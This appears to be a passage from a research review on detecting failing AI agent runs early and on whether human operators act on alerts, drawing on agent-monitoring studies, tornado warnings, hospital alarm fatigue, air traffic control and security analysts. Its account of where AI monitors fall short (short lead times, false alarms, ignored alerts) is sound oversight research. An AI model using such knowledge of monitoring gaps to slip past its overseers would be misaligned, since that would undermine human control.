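A detector can catch every failure and still leave almost no time to intervene. One older method, which looks for unusual combinations of actions, caught every failed run on three of the benchmarks, but its lead on TerminalBench was only .042 of the run's length, or about a step and a half in an average run.

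The results on τ²-Bench show what a longer horizon buys.

| Horizon | Failed runs caught | False alarms on successful runs | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 99.7% | 12.3% | .165 |
| 8 steps | 98.8% | 11.4% | .262 |
| 15 steps | 85.8% | 10.9% | .384 |
| Unlimited | 87.8% | 10.8% | .553 |

The unlimited horizon gave more than three times the lead time of the 3-step horizon but missed about one failure in eight. The false-alarm rate exceeded the intended 10% at every horizon.

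The long lead times should be treated with some caution because every task in the test also appeared in the training data. A detector can therefore do fairly well from the first few steps by recognising tasks that agents usually fail. An operator could get the same information from past records without watching the run. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured performance on new tasks or new agents.

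### From steps to seconds

In the paper's main example, a customer's phone can't send picture messages. The agent repeats the same repairs without switching the phone from its 2G network, then hands the case over unsolved at step 20. The alert comes at step 13, which is a lead of .35 (7 of 20 steps). The time those seven steps take depends on how fast the agent works. The last column below allows 10 seconds to deliver the alert and 30 seconds for a stop to take effect.

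| Time per step | Alert to end of run | Left for understanding and deciding |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 14 s | None |
| 10 s | 1 min 10 s | 30 s |
| 30 s | 3 min 30 s | 2 min 50 s |
| 1 min | 7 min | 6 min 20 s |
| 5 min | 35 min | 34 min 20 s |

An engineer who needs four minutes in total, as in the database episode, could intervene in time only if each step took at least 34 seconds. If she supervised 20 agents and the alert waited eight minutes, the average in the queueing example, she would be too late even if each step took a minute.

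The agent's speed also determines which horizon is best. Suppose the time an operator needs follows the lognormal distribution from the earlier example, with a median of four minutes, and she has to stop the run before it ends. We can roughly estimate the share of failing runs she would stop if we assume that every τ²-Bench run has the average 15.5 steps and every caught failure has the average lead.

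| Time per step | 3-step horizon | 8-step horizon | Unlimited horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 0.3% | 1% | 11% |
| 1 min | 29% | 51% | 76% |
| 5 min | 92% | 97% | 88% |

With a fast agent, the unlimited horizon is best despite the failures it misses, because alerts from the other horizons nearly always come too late. With a slow agent, even the shorter lead times are long enough, so catching more failures matters more. A developer needs to know both the agent's speed and the operator's response time to choose a horizon.

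### When signs of failure appear

A detector can't warn of a failure before the first sign of it appears. Baidya and colleagues asked three language models to read failed runs from five collections of dialogues and agent tasks, and to rate how relevant each turn was to the failure. Only 5% to 11% of turns got a high rating. On average, the first of them came 59% to 84% of the way through, which would leave about three to eight steps in a 20-step run. The models rated the turns with the whole run in view, so a detector that can't see the ending would probably recognise the same signs later.

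Agents detect their own failures even later. *BAGEN* (2026) asked models during a run whether they could still finish within their budget. In runs that eventually failed, models that had used 60% of the budget still answered yes more than 70% of the time. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, their answers became markedly more pessimistic only in the last fifth.

A warning leaves more time to intervene when an agent is stuck in a loop. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (2026) found that failed runs used an average of 47% to 64% of their tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) after the first warning, depending on the difficulty of the task. Many of these agents were repeating themselves until they reached a step limit, so there was a lot left to save. The figures exclude failed runs that never raised a warning.

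That kind of lead saves money, but it may not prevent harm. If an agent issues a wrong refund at step 10 and the alert comes at step 13 of 20, PrefixGuard's measure gives a lead of .35 although the alert is three steps late. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) criticises the measure for this reason. It distinguishes between judging a finished response, detecting a failure that has begun and warning before it begins. To tell detection from warning, researchers must know where the failure starts.

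De Negri and colleagues tested how early detectors can warn that a language model will get stuck repeating itself, a failure with a clear starting point. A rule based only on response length separated good responses from bad ones almost perfectly, because every response with a loop ran to the length limit. But the rule raised the alarm only at that limit, after the loop had begun. Detectors that read the model's internal activity did better. For two of the three models, they usually gave their first alarm before the loop began, typically 137 to 232 tokens ahead, or about three to five seconds at 50 tokens a second. Software could use that time, but a person hardly could. For the third model, the first alarm usually came after the loop had begun.

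### Failures without a decisive step

Some studies try to identify the decisive step, after which the agent can no longer reach its goal. This comes close to the harm deadline, so a detector that could identify it would be valuable. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) shows that a high score on this task may mean very little. On three sets of customer-service runs, always picking the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. Every method the paper tested on those runs, including the language model GPT-4o, did worse.

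The last-step rule does well because of how researchers label the data. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs and checked, after each change the agent made to the database, whether the correct actions could still produce the right result. The agent made the goal unreachable in only 66 runs (11.1%). In the others, it gave up with the job undone. Since those runs have no decisive step, researchers by convention label the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end. On failures where replay confirmed a decisive step, the rule did little better than chance.

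How early an alert must come depends on which of the two kinds of failure occurs. If the agent gives up, someone else can still finish the job, so a late alert only delays it. If the agent makes the goal unreachable, the alert has to come before the step that does so, which tends to fall in the middle of the run. In that case, measuring the warning time to the end of the run overstates how long the operator has to intervene.

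The share of failures with a decisive step varies widely. It was 2% for one model on retail tasks, 36% for the same model on airline tasks, and 87% for GPT-4.1 on telephone problems in the newer τ²-Bench. The 11.1% describes one model on two sets of tasks, so it shouldn't reassure anyone about agents in general. Several published methods clearly beat position-based rules on other data, so the results also don't show that locating errors is impossible.

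The paper also raises a doubt about predicting failure, because failed runs tend to be longer than successful ones. In its tests, the number of steps alone ranked a failed run above a successful one 72% of the time, compared with 79% for a detector that read the agent's internal activity. Huang and colleagues compared PrefixGuard with four older methods, but none of these simply alerts after a certain number of steps, so it isn't clear how much of PrefixGuard's lead comes from tracking what the agent is doing.

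Naagarajan and Streif used their detector to score finished runs, so they did not measure its lead time. They recommend using it to choose which runs people should review, partly because most of its alerts would be false if few runs failed.

### Whether anyone acts on the alerts

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that either stops the agent or passes the problem to a person. According to the report, it is most necessary for high-stakes actions that are hard to reverse, such as transferring money or deleting records. Research so far has mostly tested stopping the agent automatically, rather than passing the problem to a person.

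In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) built monitors that learn only from healthy runs and react when an agent departs from their pattern. The monitors warned of failures an average of 4.6 steps ahead in a simulator, but Dubey had written the signs of failure into it, so that figure doesn't describe real agents. In an outside collection of 771 failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the point where the failure began. The monitors detected none of those short failures, and with false alarms limited to 5%, the main monitor caught only about 5% of all failures.

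Simple checks did better than the monitor. One check recalculated the total in the agent's answer from the figures its tools had returned. It caught 60% of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. On the same runs, the monitor caught 54% of failures and raised false alarms on 17% of the healthy ones. Such checks work only on tasks whose answers a program can recalculate, and this one can't run until the agent has stated a total.

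The warning still came early enough because the repair was quick. A program returned 55 failed runs to the step where the agent had last gathered facts, showed the agent which check had failed, and let it continue. This rescued 45% of the runs, compared with 16% when the agent retried without this information. In a separate small test, retrying didn't help when the tool was broken.

In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label where failed runs by web agents went wrong. The model picked the first serious error that the agent never corrected, rather than the end of the run, and steps before that error counted as healthy. In 80% of 150 runs, the model's choice was within one step of a human's.

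They then simulated stopping runs when the risk score got too high. At a threshold of 0.5, detectors trained on final outcomes would have stopped 87% to 93% of successful runs, while detectors trained on the new labels would have stopped about 28%. Some of that gap may arise because final-outcome labels mark more steps as dangerous, which raises the scores. When false stops were limited to 5% of successful runs, the best version caught 23% to 24% of failing runs. With a 20% limit, it caught about 44%.

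These figures are lower than PrefixGuard's, but the test was stricter about timing. A stop counted only if it came after the serious error and before the end of the run, whereas PrefixGuard gets credit for any alert before the end. The measure therefore gives credit for detecting a mistake but not for preventing one. The test was more lenient about thresholds, because Pan and colleagues chose the best ones using the same runs they reported on.

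Apparently none of these studies showed its alerts to a human operator. Huang and colleagues and Pan and colleagues worked with recorded runs, and Dubey had a program make the repairs. The study of wasted computation also tested an automatic response, which told agents caught in a loop to search differently, but on only ten tasks. The leads are therefore upper limits on the advance warning an operator would have, and it is unknown how often she would use it to intervene correctly.

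### Tornado warnings

Weather services' records allow a rough test of whether earlier warnings are better. Simmons and Sutter (2008), in *Tornado Warnings, Lead Times, and Tornado Casualties*, analysed US tornadoes from 1986 to 2002. Warnings were associated with fewer injuries, by more than 40% at some lead times. Deaths fell as the lead time rose to about 15 minutes. At longer lead times, deaths were higher than with no warning, although this result depended on a few unusually deadly tornadoes.

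Large, violent storms are often easier to spot early, and they kill more people whatever the warning, so long warnings can be linked to more deaths without causing them. Simmons and Sutter adjusted for tornado strength, but that can't remove every difference between storms. A safer reading is that the benefit of a longer warning levels off. Someone who needs five minutes to reach a basement gains a great deal from ten minutes' warning instead of two, but little from 40 minutes instead of 20. A hospital that has to move patients may need the longer warning.

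People may also act differently when they have more warning. *A Preliminary Look at the Social Perspective of Warn-on-Forecast* (Hoekstra et al., 2011) surveyed visitors to the National Weather Center in Oklahoma. On average they wanted about 34 minutes' warning, more than twice what forecasters typically gave at the time. When asked to imagine a full hour, fewer said they would take shelter at once and more said they would flee. Most also said the situation would feel less life-threatening. These are stated intentions from people interested enough in the weather to visit a forecasting centre, so they don't show what people do in a storm. But they fit the driving experiments, in which people with more time took longer to respond.

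### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can worsen within hours, and hospitals use software to predict it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested a model from Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems, on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. At the threshold examined, the model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis and flagged 18% of all stays. Its median lead time before onset was 2.5 hours.

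Clinicians had often recognised the problem already, so the two and a half hours of warning were less useful than they sound. Only 7% of the patients with sepsis were both flagged by the model and not given antibiotics in time. Treatment was already on schedule for the other sepsis patients it flagged.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) found that Epic's model, using scores from the whole hospital stay, ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. Using only scores from before clinicians had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection, the figure was 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The model may have been picking up signs of the clinicians' own suspicion. An alert about an AI agent could be equally redundant if the detector reacts to a user's complaint or to an error message already on the screen.

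The evidence for another system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), is more favourable. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 patients with sepsis at five US hospitals whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Patients whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours had a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than other flagged patients, after adjustment for differences between the groups. In a companion study, Henry and colleagues (2022) found that prompt confirmation was associated with a first antibiotic order about 1.85 hours sooner.

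These studies compare fast and slow responses to the same kind of alert, so they don't test whether an earlier alert is better. They also can't establish that the fast response saved lives, because patients weren't randomly assigned to it. Clinicians may confirm an alert sooner when the signs are clear or when the ward has enough staff, and either could improve survival by itself. The effect on treatment times makes a causal explanation plausible. A hospital could test it by randomly assigning some wards to receive the alerts earlier than others.

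Researchers could test this for AI agents without delaying any patient's alert, by adding such a test to the replay experiment described earlier. They would randomly vary how far ahead the alert comes and count how many harms the engineers prevent.

### Early signs of ecosystem shifts

A lake can change abruptly from one stable state to another, for example when a population of predatory fish collapses and smaller fish take over. As the tipping point approaches, the lake recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Fish numbers then fluctuate more, and each measurement resembles the previous one more closely. Ecologists hoped to use these statistical changes as early warnings.

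Biggs and colleagues (2009), in *Turning Back from the Brink*, used a computer model of a lake fishery to test whether warning signs come early enough for managers to prevent a collapse. The signs did not increase much until the collapse had begun, when it was often too late to stop it.

The outcome depended on how fast the remedy worked. In one version of the model, anglers caused the decline, and managers could cut fishing quickly, so they could still reverse the shift after it was under way. In the other, shoreline building had destroyed the fish's habitat, which managers could restore only gradually, so they had to begin well before the shift, when the signs were still weak.

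The same warning can therefore leave enough time for one remedy but not for another. An operator who can cut off an agent's access in seconds may be able to wait for clear evidence. One who would have to rebuild a dataset from old records needs to act on weaker evidence and accept more false alarms, unless she can find a faster remedy. Biggs and colleagues recommend that researchers work out how high a warning indicator can rise before managers must act, because managers can't tell from a rise alone how much time they have left.

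## When operators act on alerts and when they ignore them

A timely warning prevents nothing if the operator ignores it. Researchers have filmed nurses on hospital wards leaving many alarms unanswered, and nearly all ward alarms turn out to need no action. Whether an operator is right to ignore an alert depends largely on how often alerts of that kind are true.

### Why a good detector can be wrong most of the time

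The predictive value of an alert is the share of such alerts that turn out to be true. It depends on the detector and on the base rate, the share of runs that fail. Suppose a detector catches 80% of failing runs, raises a false alarm on 10% of healthy ones, and watches agents that fail 5% of the time. In 1,000 runs, 50 fail and the detector catches 40 of them. It also raises false alarms on 95 of the 950 healthy runs. Of its 135 alerts, 40 are true, or about 30%. In general,

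predictive value = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. If only 1% of runs fail, the same detector raises 8 true alerts and 99 false ones, and its predictive value falls to about 7%.

| Share of runs that fail | Predictive value, 10% false-alarm rate | Predictive value, 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 95% |
| 5% | 30% | 81% |
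| 1% | 7% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 7% |

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) pointed out in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that, because car collisions are so rare, most collision warnings will be false even if the sensor is sensitive and seldom raises a false alarm.

Alerts become less trustworthy as agents improve. An engineer whose agents fail in 5% of runs has to look into three or four alerts to find a real failure. If the agents improve and fail in only 1% of runs, she has to look into 13 with the same detector. Catching more failures hardly helps. At the 1% failure rate, even a detector that caught every failure would be right in only 9% of its alerts, while halving the false-alarm rate instead would raise that share to 14%.

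People find this calculation hard when the figures are percentages. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) gave 48 physicians four diagnostic problems. The physicians worked out the predictive value correctly in 10% of cases when given probabilities and in 46% when given counts of patients. An engineer would probably learn more from "about 1 in 13 of these alerts is real" than from the detection rate.

### Compliance and reliance

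In *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings*, Joachim Meyer (2001) distinguished compliance, which is acting when an alert sounds, from reliance, which is assuming that all is well when none does. The engineer in the database episode complies when she opens the 14:06 message and looks into the session. She relies on the monitor when she spends the morning on other work without checking the database log.

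False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, and misses should mainly reduce reliance. Dixon and Wickens (2006) tested this in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*. Participants flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and watched for system failures with the help of automatic alerts. They were slower to act on the alerts when many were false. When the alerts missed failures, they watched the gauges themselves and did worse at their other tasks.

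The effects of false alarms and misses overlap. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) found that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses affected only reliance. One possible reason is that a false alarm interrupts the operator and makes the whole system look unreliable, whereas she may never learn of a miss. In the example with a 5% base rate, the detector misses one failure in five, but a run without an alert is still healthy 98.8% of the time, so she could go for weeks without noticing the misses.

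If someone supervising AI agents stops relying on the monitor, she has to watch the agents herself, which takes up the time they were meant to save. If she stops complying with its alerts, she keeps that time but loses the monitor's protection. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) cites earlier work by Sorkin and Woods in which a person with an alert system outperformed a person alone only when the system's false-alarm rate was fairly low.

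### Is there a minimum reliability?

Wickens and Dixon (2007) compared published experiments and suggested that people do worse with an automated aid than without one if the aid is right less than about 70% of the time.

Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, checked the 70% reliability threshold more formally for the FAA, which was considering whether to put predictions of aircraft conflicts on controllers' main radar display. Controllers thought the predictions raised too many false alerts. Across 12 studies, aids began to help at 65% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 72%. The researchers found no dependable relationship between an aid's benefit and its detection rate, false-alarm rate or predictive value. The 70% threshold is therefore a rough average from a handful of laboratory tasks.

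The threshold is also easy to misapply, because reliability here means the share of all cases the aid gets right, including those where it correctly raises no alert. The detector in the earlier example is right on 89.5% of runs when 5% of them fail, well above the threshold, yet only 30% of its alerts are true. A detector that never raised an alert would be right on 95%. Rein and colleagues ran into this problem with the conflict predictions. The software's reliability was well above the threshold when they counted a large set of cases where it correctly raised no alert, and below 39% when they counted none of those cases. So an operator can't tell from a developer's claim of "90% accuracy" how many alerts will be true.

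The experiments also gave participants more favorable conditions than most work with agents would. The original comparison included only studies that gave people all the raw information the aid used and let them know that the aid made mistakes.

### How nurses respond to monitor alarms

Much of the evidence on ignored alarms consists of nurses' opinions. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* (Lewandowska, Weisbrot and colleagues, 2020) reviewed seven survey and interview studies covering 389 intensive-care nurses. In one study, 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue could lead staff to silence or ignore alarms. These answers show that nurses recognise the problem, but they don't measure how long patients wait for someone to respond to an alarm.

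Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, used up to six cameras per room at a children's hospital to measure how long nurses took to respond to monitor alarms. They filmed 36 nurses and 40 patients for 210 hours and counted an alarm as actionable if it led to treatment or a bedside consultation, or should have. Of the alarms about patients' condition, 12.9% were actionable in intensive care and 1.0% on the general ward. When no clinician was in the room, the median time until the nurse came in or looked through the window was 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on the ward.

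The researchers then grouped alarms by how many non-actionable ones the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

| Earlier non-actionable alarms | Intensive care: median response | Intensive care: slowest quarter took more than | Ward: median response | Ward: slowest quarter took more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
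| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

A statistical model fitted to these times gives a steadier rise, from 2.8 to 5.3 to 8.5 minutes in intensive care and from 7.7 to 11.5 to 15.6 minutes on the ward. In the raw figures for the ward, the typical response after 80 or more useless alarms was no slower than before, but a quarter of alarms went unanswered for almost an hour.

This study was small, and Bonafide and colleagues could not adjust for differences between nurses or patients. They also sought out nurses whose patients set off the most alarms, and these nurses may simply have been busier. The alarm messages gave them little information, as the text on their phones contained only the room number and the word "monitor".

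*The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2017) covers 2,369 hours of recordings from a Dutch neonatal unit with private rooms, where ten infants set off 5,967 critical alarms. When no nurse was in the room, one came within 90 seconds for 26% of alarms. The median response time for that 26% was 55 seconds, and the study didn't time slower responses.

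Nurses who didn't respond to an alarm hadn't necessarily ignored it. The median low-oxygen alarm lasted 10 seconds and the median slow-heartbeat alarm 6 seconds, so most had stopped before anyone could have walked down the corridor. Nurses also told the researchers that they checked their handheld devices before deciding whether to go. Healio's *Nurse response rate to monitor alarms low in hospital pediatric units* (2019) reports that nurses on a general children's ward did not respond to 67% of alarms and often found that no further assessment or treatment was necessary. The abstract of the underlying study, *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019), reports up to 152 alarms per patient per day outside intensive care, with as few as 1% clinically important.

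*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months. About 85% were technical, such as a loose electrode. Staff confirmed the most severe alarms after a median of 11 seconds and less severe ones after 132 seconds. By the study's estimates, another 100 alarms an hour would add less than one second for severe alarms and about 21 seconds for the rest. However, pressing "confirm" is only the first part of a response. The monitors may also account for some of the difference between the two groups, because staff had to confirm severe alarms by hand, while the others could fall silent by themselves.

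### Dulled attention or sensible discounting

Hospitals usually call the problem alarm fatigue. On this view, constant alarms wear people down until they stop noticing or caring. In interviews for *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*, some nurses said that frequent alarms left them overloaded and anxious, and so less responsive.

The rival explanation is that operators learn which alerts are usually false and sensibly give them less weight. Looking into an alert is worthwhile when

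predictive value × loss avoided > cost of looking

Suppose the engineer needs five minutes to investigate an alert that has a 7% chance of being true. Investigating is worthwhile if catching a real failure saves her more than about 71 minutes of work. She would be right to ignore such alerts on a throwaway prototype and wrong to ignore them on the production database. Discounting alerts can therefore be sensible and still end in disaster if the operator misjudges what is at stake or if the one true alert looks like all the false ones.

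Much of the hospital evidence fits discounting, because nurses respond selectively. In the neonatal unit, compared with low-oxygen alarms, the odds of a quick response were 47% higher for slow-heartbeat alarms and 65% lower for ventilator alarms. The odds rose by 15% for each additional 20 seconds an alarm lasted. Nurses responded more readily to infants with acute illnesses such as sepsis than to those with chronic lung disease, whose oxygen alarms seldom required action. If constant noise had dulled the nurses' attention to alarms in general, it should have slowed all of these responses.

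A later video study by Bonafide's team found a similar pattern, with one exception. Nurses took 1.2 minutes to respond to a potentially lethal heart rhythm and 10.4 minutes to respond to other alarms, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* reports that nurses also responded faster if they had previously responded to an alarm that needed intervention. But response times rose by 15% with each hour of the shift. If that rise compounds, a response that takes 5 minutes at the start of a shift takes about 15 minutes eight hours later. This looks like tiredness, since alarms don't become less accurate later in a shift, although nurses also know their patients better by then. The researchers suggested that chronic fatigue from long exposure might matter more than the alarms of the past few hours.

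The 2015 finding fits both accounts. A nurse whose patient has set off 80 useless alarms may have stopped noticing them, or may have reasonably concluded that the next one will be useless too.

### Air traffic controllers and the "cry wolf" effect

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined whether false alerts teach controllers to ignore true ones in real work. They analysed 495 alerts warning controllers that two aircraft were getting too close. Overall, 45% were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58% between centres. If false alerts had this effect, the centres with the most false alerts should have had more missed or late responses.

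Controllers at facilities with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored true alerts or responded later. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, because they could see the conflict developing on the radar. A companion paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), also found no link between a facility's false-alert rate and aircraft coming too close to each other.

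The American results are good evidence that false alerts need not ruin compliance, but even at the worst centre over 40% of alerts were true, compared with 1% on the hospital ward. In upper airspace over West Africa, experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months to be false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness*. The American results don't show how controllers would respond to the two true alerts there.

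Estimates of the false-alert rate also depend on how researchers decide that an alert is useless. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude alerts for aircraft flying between airports were nuisances. They based this partly on how often controllers responded, so a true alert that a controller wrongly ignored could have been counted as a nuisance.

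Controllers also differ from ward nurses in having the evidence behind each alert already on their screen, which seems to matter a great deal. In four laboratory experiments with 256 participants, reported in *Decision-Making and Response Strategies in Interaction with Alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) found that when half or fewer of the alarms were true and participants couldn't check them, most participants left many alarms unanswered. The effect was much smaller when they could check an alarm against other data, even if checking took effort. The effect depended on how busy their other tasks kept them. These results favour discounting over dulled attention as the explanation, because dulled attention should have led participants to skip the check as well.

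A direct test would vary the number of alerts and their predictive value separately. Researchers could give engineers either 10 or 40 alerts in a shift and make either 10% or 50% of them true. With the other variable held constant, engineers who discount unreliable alerts should respond more slowly when fewer are true, while fatigued engineers should respond more slowly when there are 40. The total work per shift would have to stay equal, or the engineers with 40 alerts would be late simply because they had a longer queue. Halfway through, the researchers could give one group a rest and tell another, truthfully, that the detector had improved. Engineers who were tired should respond faster after the rest, and those who were discounting alerts should respond faster once they believe the detector is better.

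The reason operators ignore alerts affects what an employer should pay for. Shorter shifts and a second person on call help with fatigue, but they don't help an operator who has correctly learned that 93% of her alerts are false.

### Alarm floods

Operators leave some alarms unanswered because too many arrive at once for anyone to handle. Process engineers call this an alarm flood and have set numerical limits for it. EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of industrial equipment users, rates an average of fewer than one alarm every 10 minutes in normal operation as very likely acceptable and more than one a minute as very likely unacceptable. In the first 10 minutes after a major upset, it rates up to 10 alarms as manageable and more than 100 as excessive and likely to make the operator abandon the alarm system. Under the American standard ISA-18.2, a flood begins when one operator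 gets more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes and ends when the rate falls below 5 in 10 minutes.

The standard example is the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. An electrical storm disrupted the plant that morning, and over the next few hours the staff tried to keep part of it running. The outlet valve on one vessel was shut, although the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing in but couldn't drain, and eventually overfilled the drum that protected the flare, the stack where the plant burns off waste gas. A pipe broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and formed a cloud that exploded. The accident injured 26 people.

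In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, according to the UK Health and Safety Executive's investigation (1997). That is an average of one every 2.4 seconds. At 30 seconds each, the alarms would have taken well over two hours to handle, and the operators had 22 minutes between them. The investigators criticised the number of alarms and the way the company had prioritised them, and found that the displays gave no overview of the process. An overview comparing the liquid entering the vessel with the liquid leaving could have revealed the shut valve hours earlier.

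Such a failure can occur without fatigue or discounting, because a rested operator who believed every alarm would have done no better. Grouping alarms could help, because most alarms in a flood come from the consequences of a single fault. If a database shared by 20 agents goes down, one alert could report the outage and list the affected agents. But the list would not distinguish an agent that happened to be deleting files at that moment from the others.

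### Security analysts

The existing job most like supervising AI agents by alert may be watching company networks for intruders. Software flags suspicious activity in logs, and analysts work out from records they didn't write whether each alert reflects an attack.

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 security analysts and interviewed 21. The analysts confirmed that false alerts are very common, but attributed most of them to what the researchers call benign triggers, where the software correctly detects something unusual that has a legitimate explanation, such as an administrator running a scan. Alerts about agents will probably have the same weakness. A monitor can correctly report that an agent has opened a production session but have no record that a colleague authorised it. Fixing this requires a list of authorised sessions rather than a more sensitive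 detector.

Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate on Analyst Performance*, had two groups judge simulated alerts, with a false alarm rate of 50% for one group and 86% for the other. Both groups recognised real attacks about equally well, but in the 86% group the median participant took 40% longer, and a 47% smaller share of the alerts called real were real.

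The base rate could produce the drop in that share even if participants' judgement stayed the same. If half the alerts are false, a participant who recognises 80% of real attacks and wrongly accepts 20% of false alerts will be right about 80% of the alerts she calls real. If 86% are false, she will be right about only 39%, with no change in her judgement. The base rate does not explain the extra time as easily, and for an analyst with a queue, that time would delay every later alert.

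Serious harm can follow when operators review an alert and wrongly decide not to act on it. Before thieves took some 40 million card numbers from the US retailer Target in 2013, the company's security software had raised alerts about the intruders' programs. Target later said that its team had evaluated the activity and decided that it didn't warrant immediate follow-up.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

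**Fewer alerts.** In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* (2018), Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues put 30 nurses and nursing assistants in a simulated ward. Half got the monitor's default settings, with 18 alarms, and half got settings adapted to the patient, with 11. The group with fewer alarms dealt with 86.7% of them, compared with 68.9% in the default group. It handled 2.6% of those incorrectly, compared with 9.5%, and reported a lower workload.

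The fall in errors is the stronger result. All seven alarms that the new settings removed needed no action, so the response rate could have risen without anyone becoming more attentive. The default group dealt with about 12 of its 18 alarms on average. Those 12 could have included all eight that needed action, leaving nothing to improve, but the study didn't report responses to the two kinds of alarm separately. Anyone who evaluates a quieter alert system for AI agents should count responses to the alerts that need action, because the overall response rate will make the system look better than it is.

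Many alarms end by themselves, so a monitor that waits briefly before sounding raises fewer. Görges, Markewitz and Westenskow (2009) calculated from observations in an adult intensive care unit that a 19-second delay would have removed 67% of the alarms that staff ignored or that achieved nothing. In the Dutch neonatal unit, where the monitor already waited 10 seconds before a low-oxygen alarm, another 10 seconds would have removed about half of those that sounded with no nurse in the room. But waiting also leaves staff less time to respond. Joshi and colleagues cite research linking spells of low oxygen longer than a minute with death and disability in very premature infants, and a 20-second delay would use a third of that minute. Even a 10-second delay would be too long for an agent that can delete a database in nine seconds.

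A graded alert shows how likely it is to be true, instead of only sounding or staying silent. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) compared a four-level alert with an ordinary one while participants did a tracking task. The graded version helped only when the tracking was difficult, which is when an operator most needs to know whether to look up. Only six students took part, though each did thousands of trials. Later experiments have had mixed results. In one by Fletcher and colleagues (2017), a graded display changed where participants looked on a simulated radar screen and how readily they reported a target, but didn't make them better at telling submarines from other objects.

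*Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events* tested a wearable device that let nurses sort alarms quickly without filtering any out. In each half of the simulation, a nurse received 30 alarms, three of which were important. With the device, nurses responded to important alarms "148% faster". If that refers to speed, patients waited about 40% as long as they did without it. This result is the most relevant to agents because it measured the time people took to respond to true alerts among false ones.

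Training alone seems to help less. After nurses received a manual on managing alarms, the share of alarms they handled effectively rose from 38.9% to 46.9%, according to *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*. More than half the time, they still silenced the alarm, ignored it, switched it off or came late.

**Access to the underlying data.** Letting operators check the data behind an alert is the best-supported remedy for discounting, based on the laboratory results of Manzey and colleagues. Over half of the Dutch nurses wanted the patient's heart and breathing traces on their handheld devices. But the data have to be easy to reach. Sowan, Staggers and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, asked 30 intensive-care nurses to carry out 40 routine tasks on the type of monitor their units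 used. Only 9 could verify which blood-pressure reading had caused an alarm, and 15 could troubleshoot a false heart alarm. Those who verified the source took 26 seconds on average, and the slowest took 85.

The engineer who gets the 14:06 message is in a similar position if the evidence is somewhere in a long log. If the alert included the command that opened the session, the origin of the password and the list of people allowed to authorise it, she could check it in seconds. She would then have time to check every alert, even if only one in 13 was true.

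## How organisations turn an alert into a decision to stop

An engineer can read an alert, check it and believe it, and still be unable to stop the agent because someone else has to agree. Organisational delay is the time an organisation takes to pass an alert on, recognise what it means, find someone with the authority to stop the work, and get that person to accept the downsides of stopping.

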